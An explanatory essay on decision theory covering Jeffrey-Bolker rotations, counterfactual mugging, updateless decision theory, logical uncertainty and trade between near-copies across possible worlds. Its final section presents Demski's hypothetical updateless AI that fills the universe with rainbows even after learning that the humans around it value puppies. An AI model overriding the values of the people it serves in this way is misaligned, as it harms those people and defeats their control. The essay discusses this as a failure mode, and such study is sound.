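The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that doesn't need Savage's impossible acts. The agent assigns both a probability and a desirability to every proposition, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella". A proposition's desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. It is the average desirability of the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition holds. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends this approach because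 the agent can have beliefs about its own actions and never has to rank things it considers impossible.

Jeffrey's theory uses preferences between pieces of news as well as between acts. Ben would rather hear that the southern river has flooded, while Anna has no preference, so the theory can tell them apart. But the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that even a complete ranking of propositions usually leaves some freedom. Let P be the probability of a proposition X and V its desirability, with V set to zero for a proposition that is certain to be true. The ranking stays the same if we replace them with:

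new P(X) = P(X) × (1 + λV(X))

new V(X) = V(X) × (1 + λ) ÷ (1 + λV(X))

λ can be any number above −1 that keeps 1 + λV(X) positive for every proposition. The new desirability always rises when the old one does, so the ranking doesn't change. This transformation applies the rule that turned Anna into Ben, with 1 + λV(X) as the factor, and also multiplies the desirabilities by a constant.

An example in *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* has a traveller who can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. At first the traveller considers all four combinations of path and world equally likely. With λ = −0.5, the formulas give:

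| Path and world | Old P | Old V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Right path, Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.33 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.2 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.33 |

With the old numbers, going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right has −0.25. With the new numbers, the desirabilities are about 0.14 and −0.11, so the traveller still goes left. But the traveller's beliefs are very different. The traveller used to think that the path was unrelated to which world was actual. Now going left is evidence for Right World, whose probability given the left path is 0.3125 ÷ 0.4375, or about 0.71.

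Forum writers call this a "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation", after a picture that the post credits to Scott Garrabrant. In the picture, each proposition is an arrow that goes across by its probability and up by its probability times its desirability, so a steeper arrow represents a more desirable proposition. Rotating all the arrows together by a small enough angle changes how far across each one goes but keeps their order of steepness the same.

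Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Bayesian Utility*, argues that probability and utility have the same status because both are devices for representing a preference, so there is "nothing inherently 'epistemic'" about the probabilities. In the comments, he swaps their roles. If all the utilities are positive, we can replace each probability with probability times utility, rescaled, and each utility with −1 ÷ utility, and the preference ranking stays the same.

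An agent's ranking of news still rules out some priors. In another of Nesov's examples, someone ranks outcome *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, but would rather hear "*b* or *c*" than "*a* or *c*". That would make no sense if all three were equally likely. It makes sense if *b* is much more likely than *a*, because then "*b* or *c*" probably means *b*, while "*a* or *c*" probably means *c*. If there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be, the ranking determines the probabilities completely, because every λ except zero makes some probability negative.

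One commenter on the rotation post asked why we should call the quantity on the horizontal axis "probability" if we start with only a ranking. Another preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from requirements on consistent belief before bringing in utility. A third couldn't see how choosing a path could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world. The post's author agreed that such a correlation was weird, but thought it was "cheating" to rule it out with Savage's axioms.

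### Does it follow that there is no fact?

A rectangle with an area of 12 has sides of definite lengths, even though the area alone doesn't tell us whether it measures 3 by 4 or 2 by 6. Similarly, Anna and Ben have different beliefs even though they build the same walls. To deny this, we would have to assume that having a belief is nothing more than being disposed to make certain choices.

According to a newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists think preferences are judgements that explain choices and are not identical with them. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends Jeffrey's approach, thinks we should never have expected preferences alone to determine beliefs. He adds a separate ranking of propositions by how likely they are, with its own axioms, and this leaves only one possible set of probabilities.

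The same point counts against using Savage's theorem to show that weights are beliefs. Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg have argued that an agent can be represented by a set of probabilities without having them. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* likewise notes that even when a theorem yields a unique probability, that probability may not measure the agent's confidence. Ben's supposed 0.9 is an example.

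Evidence can't fully separate beliefs from preferences either, although it is the most natural candidate after choices, since a belief should change when evidence comes in. Suppose a gauge that is right 80% of the time predicts a southern flood. Anna's probability for the northern flood falls from 0.9 to about 0.69, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.2. When Ben multiplies his new probabilities by 1.8 and 0.2, he gets 0.36 for the north and 0.16 for the south. That ratio of 2.25 to 1 is the same as Anna's, so they will still agree about every wall. The gauge does show that part of the weight is belief, because its reading changed the weight without changing anyone's affection for the north. But Anna's and Ben's weights changed in the same way, so the change doesn't show how much of the weight was belief before the reading.

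A long record of floods gives better evidence of whether a weight is a belief or a preference. If the northern river floods in nine years out of ten, Anna's forecasts turn out to be well calibrated, meaning that things she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and Ben's do not. If Ben learns from the record and comes to share Anna's 0.9, he will start to act differently from her, since he still cares nine times as much about northern houses. He will count a northern house 81 times as heavily as a southern one, while she counts it 9 times as heavily. Their choices would stay the same only if his affection for the north faded exactly as fast as his confidence grew, which would be a strange coincidence. But this test needs many floods, and the history of the world happens only once, so we have no series of worlds against which to check a prior.

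Anna and Ben would also feel differently about a southern flood. It would surprise Anna but not Ben, who would mainly be relieved. Surprise usually shows what someone expected, and relief shows what they wanted. We could also ask them. Baccelli reports that Robert Nau, another decision theorist, thinks true probabilities make sense only if we treat them as basic and learn about them from what people say. These methods work for floods, but it is hard to say what would surprise an agent that has not yet observed anything.

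Finally, beliefs help explain more than one kind of behaviour. If Anna also moves her furniture out of a northern cellar, bets a friend that the north will flood and packs a bag before visiting her northern cousins, the simplest explanation is that she expects a flood there. Otherwise we would need separate explanations based on her attitudes to furniture, money and cousins. Ben's choice of walls would also change if he stopped favouring the north, whereas Anna's wouldn't depend on such favouritism if she had none.

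This is a good reason to treat most everyday weights as beliefs, including the walker's 0.6 for rain, but it is a weaker reason to treat weights on whole worlds that way. An agent who cares half as much about some world discounts everything in it by the same factor, so its behaviour is as uniform as that of an agent who thinks the world half as likely. Joyce's extra ranking would settle whether the weights are beliefs or preferences for someone who finds some worlds more likely than others before seeing any evidence. Someone who accepts Wei Dai's caring interpretation denies having any such opinion about whole worlds, and can report only how much they care about each one.

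## Should I care about a world I have learned is not mine?

Anna and Ben don't know which river will flood, so the weight they give to each flood could partly be a belief about which world they are in. We can exclude such beliefs by offering an agent a choice whose only benefit is in a world it already knows is not its own.

### The counterfactual mugging

Nesov described such a choice in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You had never heard of this game, you will never meet Omega again, and you will get nothing for paying.

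By the weights you would have given the two sides before the toss, being someone who pays is a very good deal:

value of paying = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refusing is worth $0. If you update when you learn that the coin landed tails, you give heads a weight of 0 and tails a weight of 1, so paying is worth −$100.

Let H and T be the weights you give to the heads and tails worlds when you decide. If every dollar is worth the same to you, you should pay exactly when H × 10,000 is greater than T × 100, which means H must be more than one hundredth of T. So you should pay even if you give the heads world only a fiftieth of the weight of the tails world. We can measure the weight more precisely by changing the price. If the most you would pay is $2,500, you give the heads world a quarter of the weight of the tails world.

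One way to treat even this weight as a belief is to suppose that Omega makes its prediction by running an exact copy of you in the heads world and telling it that the coin landed tails. You then can't be sure that you aren't the copy, and you might pay on the chance that you are. But Omega may be able to predict you without running a copy, just as we can often predict our friends. Nesov also rules out the idea that the money goes to another you in some other branch of quantum physics. He stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost all branches, so almost no version of you receives the $10,000.

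A commenter tried to make the case more realistic. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, which cost $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Two readers said yes, but others pointed out that you have a friendship to keep up and would like Bob to do such things again, which are reasons to pay in the world you are in. LessWrong attributes another version to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega made such offers regularly. This version has the same problem, because an Omega that visits regularly might bring you $10,000 next time.

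### Updateless decision theory

The updateless theory that Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) recommends paying. He treats the agent as a computer program, and each possible world as a larger program that may run the agent's program. The agent has a list of the worlds it cares about and a utility function that ranks the ways they could all turn out together. When it receives an observation, it works out what would happen across the whole list under each possible response, and picks the response with the best overall result.

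Suppose the agent starts with $100. If it responds to "tails" by paying, it ends up with nothing in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both. Paying is therefore better by an average of $4,950, as we found above. When the agent sees tails, it learns that it is now choosing its response to tails, but the average still includes the heads world.

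In most cases, as with the umbrella, the agent still does what an updating agent would, because it can ignore any world that its present decision doesn't affect. If it has to predict the colour of each ball drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls, its best policy is to give red a probability of 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. The two kinds of agent can act differently when a decision in one world affects another, as it does through Omega's prediction.

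In this theory the weights are part of the preferences from the start. Wei Dai's agent ranks whole lists of histories, and we can split that ranking into a weight and a utility for each world only if the agent values what happens in each world independently of the others. He also suggests giving an AI preferences over all mathematical structures. Tegmark has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, and Wei Dai thinks we can't rule this out. But he adds that we might care about mathematical structures directly, in which case they wouldn't have to exist physically to matter. The AI would try to "optimize" mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. To build it, we would have to know how an agent should handle mathematical questions it can't answer and how to turn vague human preferences into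 exact ones about mathematical objects, and Wei Dai left both problems open.

In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he later recalled that the theory had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several puzzles, including his original one about how to reason when there may be many copies of you. Nobody knew then that its open problems would remain unsolved for so long.

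### Nesov's argument about relevance

Nesov drew a more general conclusion in a forum discussion about simulated worlds. An agent that chooses by consequences has to rely on its own picture of them, which Nesov calls its map, and different agents' maps may depict different worlds. The worlds on an agent's map are the ones that matter to it, so he finds it natural to treat a world's relevance as an aspect of the agent's preference. A world can matter to an agent without being real, simulated inside a real one, or even logically consistent. An agent with suitable preferences could care more about an impossible world than about the real one.

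Nesov makes this more plausible by starting with simulations. Suppose someone will simulate a certain world only if a thousand coins all land the same way. If I have to choose between helping that world and helping the real one, I should obviously help the real one. But if my choice affects only that simulation and another equally unlikely one, the two simulations deserve all my attention, because nothing I choose will affect the real world. Nesov then asks what changes if nobody will ever simulate a world at all. To him, the difference between an absurdly unlikely simulation and none isn't obviously important. He thinks a world's connection to the real world may at some point stop determining how much it matters, although he allows that human preferences may strongly favour worlds that are close to ours in origin.

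One might ask how anybody could affect a world that nobody simulates. Another participant answered by changing Omega's prize to a month's holiday wherever you like. Neither you nor Omega needs to work out where you would have gone or what you would have done, but you might still find the thought of that holiday attractive enough to hand over $100.

The argument about maps overlooks that a world can be on a map because of a belief. Rain is on the walker's map because the walker thinks it may rain, and the walker will remove it after learning that the day will be dry. The argument works better for a world that stays on the map after the agent learns that it lives in a different one. If you pay Omega for the sake of the heads world, you aren't mistaken about the coin, and no further evidence about it would change your mind. Your reason for still considering that world must be something about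 you. But this shows only that agents can have preferences about worlds they know aren't theirs, and a critic can still say that they shouldn't.

### Is "actual" more than a label?

It is hard to imagine what an agent could be thinking when it pays Omega, but the forum post *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010) offers three possibilities.

- The agent thinks that all possible worlds are equally real and that it is acting in all of them at once. It makes things worse in one to make them better in another.
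- The agent thinks that only one world is actual but goes on caring about the others. It is glad that a merely possible version of itself got $10,000.
- The agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its own act there is right. An act is right if it scores highest on a fixed formula that the agent's builders gave it. This makes the agent a deontologist, someone who judges acts by a rule and not by their results.

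The post's author prefers the deontological account because it lets us say the agent learns something. The agent finds out that the coin landed tails, stops believing in the heads world, and pays because paying is right. The formula includes the heads world, but the agent doesn't have to think any such world exists.

A commenter couldn't see how the first two accounts differ. If the weight an agent gives each world doesn't depend on which one is actual, the commenter argued, then actuality is "just an XML tag that the agent doesn't care about", meaning a label in a data file that the program never reads. The commenter also asked why such an agent would work out which world has the label. Another objection was that a decision-making algorithm can care only about what it can access in its own mind, which doesn't include the actual world. The author replied that an agent is a particular run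 of an algorithm, and that not every algorithm is run, so there is a fact about which worlds are actual even if the agent's decision procedure never uses it.

I think both sides are partly right. An updateless agent uses its observation, because it has to know that it saw tails to choose its response to tails. It doesn't need the claim that the tails world is the only real one, but that is because Wei Dai designed it that way. An updating agent uses that claim whenever it sets a world's weight to zero, so the updateless agent's indifference doesn't show that actuality is an empty idea.

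Another complaint about the deontological account is that it fits any agent. We can always say that an agent does what its own formula approves of, and one critic said that this just puts the agent in an opaque box and labels the box "right". The author answered that updateless agents need this treatment more than others, since they seem to consider things they know will never happen. The account does show that someone could pay Omega without caring about the heads world. The weight of one half would then be part of a rule, and the belief or preference behind it would have to come from the agent's builders.

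### Worlds where arithmetic is different

Another commenter on the same post pointed out that updateless agents go further than most believers in many worlds. If such an agent's prior is spread over all ten values of some remote digit of pi, it will keep weighing all ten cases after it has calculated the digit, although nine of them are impossible.

Nesov had already adapted the mugging to this situation in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks you for $100. It says that if the digit had been odd, it would have paid you $10,000, provided you are someone who pays when the digit is even. Before you know the digit, you would give even and odd a weight of one half each, so paying is worth $4,950, as before. Once you know it, you also know that the world with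 the prize is one where mathematics is different.

It isn't clear how Omega could work out what you would do in an impossible case. Nesov suggests that Omega finds the step in your program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer with the opposite one, and runs the rest. It could treat a coin the same way, by replacing your memory of heads with a memory of tails.

One commenter asked whether Nesov would also pay if the fact were that 0 is even. Nesov replied that a remote digit of pi affects very little else that we know, whereas the evenness of small numbers is involved in nearly everything, so it would be harder to change in a counterfactual, though he saw this as a difference of degree. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, and that Omega's verdict would depend on how somebody had programmed it.

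People have since looked for a better rule. One proposal in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) is to compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, the false statement "the digit is even" implies everything, so we can prove from it both that you would pay and that you wouldn't. Omega should believe whichever has the shorter proof. But this could penalise you just because the digit is easy to calculate. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes giving each mathematical theory a quality between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. A slightly inconsistent theory would then count for more than a wildly inconsistent one. This also ran into trouble over what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

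Even if we solved these technical problems, we would still have to decide whether to care about impossible worlds. In the 2012 post, a forum member called cousin_it asks whether you should keep accepting deals that help copies of you in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 after you have worked out that it is 4. It seems that an agent willing to bet on digits of pi would have to keep accepting them. While it doesn't know the digit, it expects to gain from being an agent that pays, so it would want its later self to pay however obvious the answer had become. The agent would need a second prior, over mathematical statements, which cousin_it describes as recording its creator's arbitrary "logical degrees of caring".

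Some evidence suggests that we care about impossible worlds. Most people would give a penny to save their family from dying if a certain remote digit of pi is even, and another penny to save them if it is odd, though one of these dangers is impossible. But I suspect almost everyone who then calculated the digit would want back the penny they gave for the impossible case.

A commenter on cousin_it's post defended that reaction. An ordinary prior compares the worlds in a fixed collection, and an agent that makes an observation learns only where it is in that collection. An agent that sees a proof learns about the collection itself, for example that one of the supposed worlds was never in it. It therefore has a reason to judge its whole strategy again, and the commenter tentatively advised not paying. This gives us a principled way to care about the heads world without caring about worlds where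 2 + 2 = 5. The drawback is that an agent that doesn't yet know the digit will expect its own future behaviour to lose it money.

### The case for keeping the $100

The simplest objection to paying is that nothing is left to gain. The coin has landed, and in Nesov's description, whatever you do will change nothing else in reality. An agent that pays is $100 poorer in the only world it believes exists.

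Defenders of paying often ask you to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega says that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay after tails. You would certainly wish you were the sort of person who pays. If you want to be that sort of person, they say, you had better pay when the coin lands tails. But a sceptic in the original discussion replied that the two results are no longer equally likely. I can regret not being the sort of person who pays and still have no reason to pay now that the chance of profit is gone.

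An updating agent can agree with all the calculations made before the toss. If it knew about the game by then, it would sign a contract that cost it $1,000 if it refused to pay after tails, and after tails it would hand over the $100 to avoid the larger loss. In Nesov's case, the agent learns about the game too late to sign such a contract.

According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories are inconsistent over time, because agents who follow them refuse Omega when it asks but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a post by Martín Soto, disputed this. Philosophers call an agent "sophisticated" if it predicts its own later choices and plans around them. A sophisticated agent knows that it won't pay after tails, so it never plans to pay and never abandons a plan. Wei Dai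 agreed that this agent is consistent in the usual sense, but said that it doesn't endorse its own way of deciding, because if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. The reader asked in turn whether the kind of instability Soto had in mind is a defect. Someone who thinks that reasons change when the facts change will expect to want different things before and after the toss.

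In another version of the game, payers do better however the coin lands. After heads, Omega asks for $100 and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after tails. After tails, it asks for $100 and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after heads. An agent that ignores the world it isn't in refuses in both cases and gets nothing, while an agent that pays in both always ends up with $9,900. Omega can ask for $200 after tails instead, so that the two situations differ. Otherwise, an agent that knows it will act the same way in both could pay without caring about the other world, since its payment here shows what it would do there. This is a good argument for being a payer in that game, but it doesn't carry over to Nesov's, where the person who pays after tails gets nothing back.

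### The cost of never updating

An agent that never changes its weights still needs a source for them. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the one half in Nesov's calculation came from, given that you first heard about the coin when Omega told you how it had landed. An agent whose prior gave such coins only a 0.5% chance of landing heads would refuse to pay, because that chance is below the 1/101 threshold for paying.

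The prior also has to cover other beings that might have appeared. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an updateless agent has a chance p of meeting No-mega and a chance 1 − p of meeting Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. The agent should pay only if p is less than about a third. Even after meeting Omega, the agent still has to consider how likely it was to meet No-mega instead.

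The AI researcher Abram Demski gives a sharper example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). You pay Omega, and a week later it comes back with the same request, based on the same coin toss. You already know the coin landed tails, but your prior still gives heads and tails one half each, so you pay again. After a year of weekly visits, you have lost $5,200.

Soto objects that agents face a trade-off. Learning helps them act well in the world they are in, but if they let what they learn change their decisions, they lose the benefits of cooperating with the selves they might have been. He illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players can each be aggressive or give way, and the outcome is disastrous if both are aggressive. A player who waits to see what the other does will give way to an aggressive opponent, and an opponent who knows this will be aggressive. A player therefore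 does better to commit before learning too much, and even thinking about the other player counts as learning. But if two updateless agents each start out confident that the other will give way, both could commit to aggression and end up with the worst outcome. Soto doubts that even superintelligent AI systems would all settle on the same degree of updatelessness, since they may begin with different priors.

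Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to be afraid of information, because it can learn everything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this and said he had exaggerated in calling such agents scared. His concern was when an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this using its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently and may clash.

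Another reader proposed that agents should update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent would pay when Omega tosses a coin, refuse when Omega uses a digit of pi, and never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, doubted that the two kinds of information can be sharply separated, and feared that other agents might still profit by committing before doing the calculations. The reader didn't see why the line was blurred. They were willing to accept some losses because they had been "horrified by the mess" that comes from refusing to update on logic.

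Demski would let the prior change a little. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he edited in May 2026, concedes that the ordinary updateless theory "in some senses, does not learn", and says the open-minded version allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* who helped to formulate the idea says an agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, or when it thinks harder about how to choose a prior. This would let the agent adopt an objective prior if it became convinced that one existed. It would not help somebody who is tired of Omega's weekly visits, because that person has not thought of a new possibility and may still accept the original probability of one half.

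The updateless theory has also gained some mathematical support. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about when agents that follow versions of the theory will keep their properties over time. These results are relevant to Wei Dai's test of whether an agent would want to rewrite itself.

In *Coherent Care*, a later essay, Demski argues that we should judge a way of deciding by how well it does on average over a whole problem, including the parts that an agent in one situation knows it will never see. By that standard, accepting Omega's deal is better. He admits that the theory has a disadvantage, because the agent has to supply a prior, while rival theories need only the agent's present beliefs and values. A critic can also reject the standard, because averaging over both sides of the coin already gives weight to the side that didn't come up.

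The essay then makes the answer depend on the agent's uncertainty about its values. Suppose each view the agent might take of what it should care about goes with a different group of worlds. Demski suggests treating the groups as separate parties and requiring only that the agent never pass up a change that would help one group without harming another. If all the worlds belong to one group, the agent follows the ordinary updateless theory and pays. If the groups are small enough that heads and tails fall in different ones, paying would take $100 from one group to enrich another, and the agent may behave exactly like one that updates.

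## How can near-copies in different worlds value different things?

Paying Omega makes most sense if the version of you who gets the $10,000 wants the same things you do. It makes less sense if that version has taken up a cause you detest, or wants the money only for itself. Near-copies are agents with the same or almost the same mind but a different location, world or recent observation. They can disagree about what should happen for several reasons, and the reason affects whether they have anything to offer each other.

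### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements between near-copies come from the words "I", "here" and "this world". Suppose someone copies a patient overnight, and the two wake up with one dose of medicine between them. Both think "I want the medicine", but each wants a different person to get it, even if their minds are identical. Philosophers call words like "I" indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them, and a value stated with them is an indexical value. A robot programmed to gather resources for itself would compete with an exact copy of itself in the same way.

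Near-copies can also disagree because they weight the same worlds differently. Two charity directors might both want as many people as possible to have enough to eat, wherever those people are. One lives in a world where a coin landed heads and the other in a world where it landed tails, and each gives their own world a weight of 0.9 and the other world 0.1. A scheme could feed 100 people in the heads world or 200 in the tails world. The director in the heads world scores these options at 90 and 20, while the director in the tails world scores them at 10 and 180.

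Near-copies can come to value different things because their histories differ. Suppose the lives of two copies of a student diverge at age twenty, and one becomes a diver and the other a monk. At fifty, the diver wants to leave a fortune to a coral reef and the monk wants to leave it to a library, and neither would change their mind after hearing the other's life story.

Some apparent disagreements between near-copies come from different circumstances rather than different values. A doctor gives a patient penicillin, while the doctor's near-copy in another world withholds it because the patient there is allergic. Each would approve of what the other did.

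We can tell whether near-copies really disagree by asking each of them what should happen in both worlds. The doctors will give the same answers, but the patient's copies won't, and neither will the diver and the monk. Before the copying, when there was only one person to satisfy, the patient could have settled who would get the medicine. The diver and the monk would have to go back thirty years to do the same.

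### Where selfish values come from

Nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain, so it is not obvious how people come to care about themselves in particular. In *Where Do Selfish Values Come From?* (2011), Wei Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent.

- The agent values its own perceptions. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, works like this.
- The agent has fixed values that rank whole worlds, and its builders include a detailed description of the agent in those values.
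- The agent starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

If an agent cares about fewer possible worlds after each observation, it and its copy could come to value different things merely because they first saw different rooms.

Wei Dai points out that this agent and the one that values its perceptions both refuse to pay Omega, and that neither is reflectively consistent, meaning each would want to rewrite itself. In a simpler example from the discussion, a machine is about to copy an egoist, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, it expects 0.5 units if the chooser is selfish and 1 if the chooser is generous. It therefore wants the chooser to be generous, but a chooser who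 is still an egoist will take the single unit.

An AI with shrinking concern would solve this by freezing its present values, becoming an agent with a fixed description of itself. Wei Dai thinks a person might instead decide that letting their values change with each observation was a mistake, and restore their earlier values. Someone who restored them all the way back to the first observation would no longer be selfish. People might also keep their inconsistent way of deciding because they value not becoming too alien. Wei Dai didn't know which was right.

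One reader thought a selfish agent needs no description of itself, because its values can refer to whoever holds them. The reader compared this to a memory address, which refers to different data on different computers. This explains how one brain state can produce two rival wishes, but the egoist in the copying example would still want to change itself. Another reader wondered whether people are selfish or just falsely assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own, and suspected that a brain scan couldn't settle this without a moral judgement about how to describe people. This is the old difficulty of telling beliefs from preferences.

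Wei Dai still listed the problem as open in 2023. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that updateless decision theory avoids it only by assuming that agents have no indexical values, although humans seem to have them. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that copies who value themselves more than each other are like a person who keeps putting off unpleasant work. Today's self and tomorrow's self disagree about who should do it, and a rational person negotiates between them. She thinks rationality always requires committing in advance to caring about your copies. That is persuasive for an egoist who knows that the machine is about to copy it, but a copy that wakes up already facing the choice has no selfish reason to negotiate.

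### Keep or share

Suppose a fair coin decides whether agent A or agent B controls the world. Whoever gets control can either keep everything, which is worth 10 by their own values and 0 by the other agent's, or share, which is worth 7 by each agent's values.

| | Heads: A has control | Tails: B has control |
|---|---|---|
| Both would keep | A 10, B 0 | A 0, B 10 |
| Both would share | A 7, B 7 | A 7, B 7 |

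If A gives both worlds equal weight, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 when both keep and 7 when both share. The same is true of B, so they have good reason to make a deal. Now suppose A sees heads and counts only the heads world. A loses 3 by sharing and gains nothing, because B's side of the deal would have helped A only in the tails world. B would refuse to share after tails for the same reason.

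More generally, if A gives B's world a weight of *w* and its own world 1 − *w*, keeping is worth 10 × (1 − *w*) to A and sharing is worth 7. A gains from the deal only if *w* is more than 0.3. So whether a trade can benefit both agents depends on the weights, even when both know exactly what each of them wants.

A also needs values that someone else can serve. If A wants to protect coral reefs, B can do that in the tails world. But if A wants only its own comfort and doesn't exist in the tails world, B has nothing to offer A, however much weight A gives that world.

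### Can anything that happens there matter to B?

Nesov had argued for this kind of trade in a discussion of Wei Dai's post *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). The axiom lets an agent judge what happens in one possible world without looking at the others, and Wei Dai thought it fails when you are unsure which copy you are. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and each of you wakes up with three buttons. One gives you vaccine A, one gives you vaccine B, and the third gives A to the original and B to the clone. If you want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, you should press the third. How good it is for you to get vaccine A therefore depends on what your copy gets. Nesov replied that the axiom is only an approximation for separate possible worlds too, because agents in different worlds can trade.

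In his example, history forks with equal chances into a world that contains A and a world that contains B. Each agent can produce some value for itself or more for the other, say 10 or 16. Before the fork, each can then expect 5 if both are selfish and 8 if both work for the other. Nesov added that each must be able to tell whether the other will keep the deal, as Omega can in the mugging.

One opponent accepted Omega's deal as a condition of getting a good offer, but rejected this one. The opponent argued that B can't use whatever A makes for it, because the product is in a different world and nobody can send it across. Nesov answered that utility is a measure taken once everything has been counted, not something people use, and that a measure has no location. One could deny that A can produce anything of value to B, but one couldn't accept that A produces it and still say it doesn't matter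 to B.

The opponent then took up that denial, saying that A can't produce value for B because A's world doesn't contain B. Nesov thought this was no reason to ignore a world, because people care about what happens after they die and wouldn't accept a penny a day for life in return for everyone else's eternal torture afterwards. The opponent replied that such concern counts because it affects how people feel while they are alive, and that other things, such as sex, are worth having only in a world where one is alive to enjoy them.

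The opponent then realized they had confused the action that produces value with the value itself. Nesov's example already stipulates that A can produce value for B. The opponent accepted the argument "so far", but had a vague feeling that Nesov had applied it to cases where that stipulation doesn't hold. Nesov agreed that the same goods can be worth different amounts in different worlds, so the best thing to make for B might differ between A's world and B's own. But Nesov maintained that a given amount of value to B counts the same wherever it comes from. A third participant doubted this last claim, because a measure of value can depend on location, as it does for people who discount the future.

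Nesov won the exchange mainly because of what he had stipulated. The dead are absent from a later part of the actual world, so his torture example shows that people care about parts of that world without them, but not that they care about a history that never happened. Whether A can serve B's values from another world depends on what B values, and A can't do so if B wants only its own comfort.

Another critic said that Nesov had merely spread a prisoner's dilemma over two worlds. In that game, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Keep or share has this structure even when A and B weigh the worlds equally. If B would share, A expects 8.5 from keeping and 7 from sharing. If B would keep, A expects 5 from keeping and 3.5 from sharing. The critic agreed that both would do better by cooperating, "but that doesn't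 make it happen", and asked for a mechanism. Equal weights give A and B something to trade, but A still needs a reason to believe that B's choice depends on A's.

### Nosy neighbours

Giving weight to other worlds has so far made cooperation easier, but it can also lead an agent to impose one world's values on a world where different values hold. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) gives the example of an updateless AI whose builders don't know whether humans value puppies or rainbows, and give each possibility a weight of one half. In rainbow world, where humans value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. In puppy world, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. The AI will learn which world it is in within three seconds of being switched on.

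| Policy | If each value counts only in its own world | If each value counts equally in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If each value counts only in its own world, the best policy is to learn what humans want and make it. Now suppose each value counts in both worlds. If the rainbow values are the right ones, rainbows in puppy world count too, and if the puppy values are the right ones, so do puppies in rainbow world. Always making rainbows then scores 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, more than any other policy. The AI will fill the universe with rainbows even after it learns that the humans around it love puppies.

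Demski calls values that apply to other worlds "nosy neighbours" and values that don't "nice neighbours". A reader disliked the second name because someone with such values wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured. That objection suggests why people might have nosy values. Someone who likes chess needn't want a near-copy who hates chess to play it, but someone who thinks torture is wrong will usually oppose it even in a world where their near-copy approves of it.

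What happens in puppy world can affect how good rainbow world is, because each world can contain facts about the other. For example, somebody in rainbow world might run a detailed simulation of puppy world. And if mathematical statements are true or false, some of them describe worlds very like puppy world. Values that depend on such facts are called nosy, and a person can have them without believing in Lewis's concrete worlds.

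One commenter thought that making rainbows was simply correct, because if neither set of values depends on which world the rainbows or puppies are in, the AI might as well make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed that this is right if our preferences really are half for puppies and half for rainbows. But if the one-half is our degree of belief about which values are truly ours, and they turn out to be the puppy values, making only rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe.

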